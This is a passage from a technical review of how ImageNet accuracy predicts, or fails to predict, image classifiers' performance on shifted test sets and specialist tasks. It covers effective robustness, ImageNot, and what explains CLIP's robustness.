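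Although the models lost a lot of accuracy on ObjectNet, those that did better on ImageNet also did better there. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on several sets of unmodified photographs and video frames collected differently from ImageNet's images. For models trained on ImageNet alone, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly and explained about 95% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet.

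A new method may raise accuracy on ObjectNet simply by producing a better ImageNet model. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. A model with 80% on ImageNet should get about 68.6% on ImageNetV2, according to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, so one that got 71% would have an effective robustness of 2.4 points.

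Few methods had any effective robustness. Training networks to withstand blur, noise and other artificial damage helped with such damage, but robustness to it correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Networks trained on images altered to fool them had 6.7 points of effective robustness to small changes between video frames, but they had lost so much accuracy overall that ordinary networks did better on those frames.

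Cutting ImageNet-1k to as little as one thirty-second of its images lowered accuracy on both test sets but did not change effective robustness. Training on much larger outside collections sometimes raised effective robustness, but usually by only one or two points. The 101-layer ResNet that Sun and colleagues pretrained on 300 million images had no effective robustness, so it gained only as much on ImageNetV2 as expected from its higher ImageNet score.

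The way researchers choose the new images also affects how far ImageNet gains carry over. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Weaker models score close to chance on it, while stronger models gain at least eight points on it for each extra point on ImageNet. A test built from one model's mistakes is very hard for models of that generation and much easier for the next, so fast progress on it is weak evidence of greater robustness in general.

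In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern outside ImageNet with more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours. In one experiment, models learned to classify satellite photographs taken before 2013 and were then tested on photographs from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy on the older photographs explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on the newer ones, on a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%. Models followed the same linear relationship even when the amount of training data, the training time or the settings changed.

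There were clear exceptions:

- **Tissue samples.** Miller and colleagues trained models to spot breast cancer in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one. Strong data augmentation narrowed the range without closing it.
- **Camera traps.** For models trained from scratch to recognise wildlife, accuracy at the familiar camera locations explained only 54% of the variation at new ones. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a separate and much tighter line.
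- **Noisy labels.** Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better accuracy on familiar images do worse on new ones. Their proof covers only linear classifiers.

The tissue result is a warning for anyone who chooses a medical model by its score at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

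### From photographs of objects to specialist tasks

All these tests use new pictures but keep the task the same. People often fine-tune an ImageNet model for a task of their own. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on 12 datasets and found that ImageNet accuracy strongly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. However, all 12 datasets were collections of pictures from the web.

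Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, repeated the comparison on six datasets that people had gathered for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned the training settings extensively for each. Older models such as AlexNet did worse, so over the whole range there was a clear upward trend. The table shows what was left of it among models above 70% on ImageNet. Each dataset has its own measure of performance, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

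| Task | Training images | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap pictures | 14,071 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 46,372 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Grading eye disease in diabetes | 2,930 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 21,600 | 0.0 | 0.05 |

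The correlations are weak, so even the larger gains are uncertain. The smaller ones are too small to detect. For cassava leaves, with 4,279 test images and an accuracy near 89%, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, more than four times the gain expected from a ten-point improvement on ImageNet. In the public contest on cassava leaves, the winning team found that MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, scored 89.4%, about the same as EfficientNet-B4 (89.5%) and higher than a vision transformer (88.8%).

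A flat line could also mean that a task is nearly solved. This is probably true of the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored above 98.5%. The eye disease task still left room for improvement. Fang and colleagues scored it by agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. With stronger augmentation, larger images and extra training pictures, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. These changes had raised both scores by at least 0.03, and the best single network in the winning contest entry reached 0.927. Better training and more data for the task therefore improved scores, while switching to a network design that does better on ImageNet did not.

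Fang and colleagues found that the number of classes, the number of training images and the size of the models did not explain the difference from the 2019 result. Their procedure also reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the correlation is strong on datasets whose images, like ImageNet's, come from the web. For models of the same design, pretraining on CLIP's more varied images instead of ImageNet improved the results on camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves, but not consistently on the other three tasks.

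### A deliberately different ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether researchers would have picked the same winners if they had spent the decade competing on another dataset. They built one with 1,000 classes and 1,000 training images per class, like ImageNet, and made it different in other respects:

1. They collected nouns from WordNet that appear in the captions of LAION's 5 billion image-text pairs, and removed every class that overlaps with ImageNet.
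2. They removed rare, offensive and ambiguous classes, and kept those whose captions best matched the WordNet definition.
3. For each class, they chose images by comparing captions with the definition, using a language model that had never trained on ImageNet. Nobody checked the pictures.

The resulting labels are much noisier than ImageNet's, and a network learned to tell the two datasets apart with 97% accuracy.

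Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, from AlexNet to vision transformers and ConvNeXt. They already knew the ImageNet ranking, so to avoid adjusting models until they matched it, they gave every model the same tuning budget and widened the search only if some model failed to train.

All nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies relative to AlexNet's were also nearly the same. The best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and a line fitted to all the models' ratios had a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. Absolute accuracies were much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with about 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

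How closely gains on ImageNet match gains on ImageNot depends partly on the measure. From AlexNet to the best model, the error fell by about two thirds on ImageNet but by only one third on ImageNot. Noisy test labels would produce this difference, because they add error that no model can remove. ImageNot was also worse for pretraining, since its features did notably worse than ImageNet's when they were kept fixed and a new last layer was trained for CIFAR-10. A dataset with poor labels can therefore rank designs correctly and still be a poor source of training data.

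### Why rankings carry over and small gains often do not

The same order on ImageNot is consistent with the flat lines on eye disease and cassava leaves if ImageNet accuracy is a good guide to web pictures and a poor guide to others, as Fang and colleagues suspect. ImageNot resembles ImageNet, since both consist of web pictures of things that WordNet has a noun for, with about a million training images. Resemblance to ImageNet cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the microscope images look nothing like ImageNet and had the steepest slope, while the leaf photographs look fairly similar and had almost none. The room for improvement on a task probably matters as well.

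Training-set size may also affect whether gains carry over. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each network on a million images, which may be enough for a more capable design to show its advantage, while Fang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on about 3,000 to 46,000 images. Neither study varied training-set size directly. Fang and colleagues also cite a test of 500 convolutional networks on a broader set of datasets, several of which did not come from the web. Accuracy on those datasets correlated poorly with ImageNet accuracy when the networks were trained from scratch, and more strongly when they were pretrained on ImageNet.

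The size of the gaps between models also matters. The nine designs span almost 30 points of ImageNet accuracy, and several differ by many points. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10 from scratch, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. Their result is good evidence that researchers would have recognised the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet on almost any large set of web images, but not that a gain of 0.3 points on ImageNet would reappear elsewhere. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what benchmark scores can justify, finds that the order of models is largely stable across datasets and measures, while finer comparisons depend on the measure.

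### What more varied training images change

OpenAI's CLIP models were the first to depart clearly from the line. They lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. They also lost much less on sketches, artworks and ObjectNet's household photographs. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so it was unclear from these results which difference was responsible.

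Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text to name the classes at test time, and the contrastive training method. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images from Flickr. They then trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. The caption-trained models fell roughly on the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so language by itself had not made them more robust.

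Fang and colleagues also pretrained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, using only the pictures, then fine-tuned it with labels obtained by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. Without using a language model, the network reached about the same accuracy as CLIP training. Earlier experiments with random subsets had shown that more images of the same kind do not add effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more varied mix of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's advantage. Captions helped indirectly, because researchers could use images of every kind without labeling them.

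The best model in the caption experiment reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this low accuracy and still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Taori and colleagues, who ran the ImageNet subset experiments, also warned that the argument against dataset size might not hold for datasets larger than ImageNet-1k.

If the variety of its training data explains CLIP's advantage, part of that advantage may come from having trained on pictures like the new test images. A web crawl includes sketches, cartoons and photos of badly lit kitchens.

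Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite a study that found effective robustness falls almost steadily as a pretrained model trains further on the target dataset. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet to raise its ImageNet score may therefore reduce its advantage on other images.

The relabelled validation set of Volkov and colleagues provides newer evidence. All ten of their models did worse on toys, drawings and other imitations than on single-label images in general:

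| Type of model | Loss on imitations (points) |
|---|---|
| Multimodal language models (three) | 1.3–2.3 |
| Image-text models (three) | 3.7–4.2 |
| EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 | 4.2–5.9 |
| DINOv3 | 7.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 9.8 |

Volkov and colleagues suggest that training with language helps models cope with stylised images. This seems to conflict with the caption experiment, in which language added nothing when the training images were the same. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of language, because the ten models trained on different images. It also uses only 410 imitations, so the margin of error on each model's score is about three points or more, and the multimodal language models started with lower accuracy, so they had less to lose. Label errors further complicate such comparisons, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that they are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in the shifted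 test sets as in ImageNet. To separate the effect of language from that of image variety in today's models, researchers would have to repeat the caption experiment at a much larger scale, with the same images for every model.
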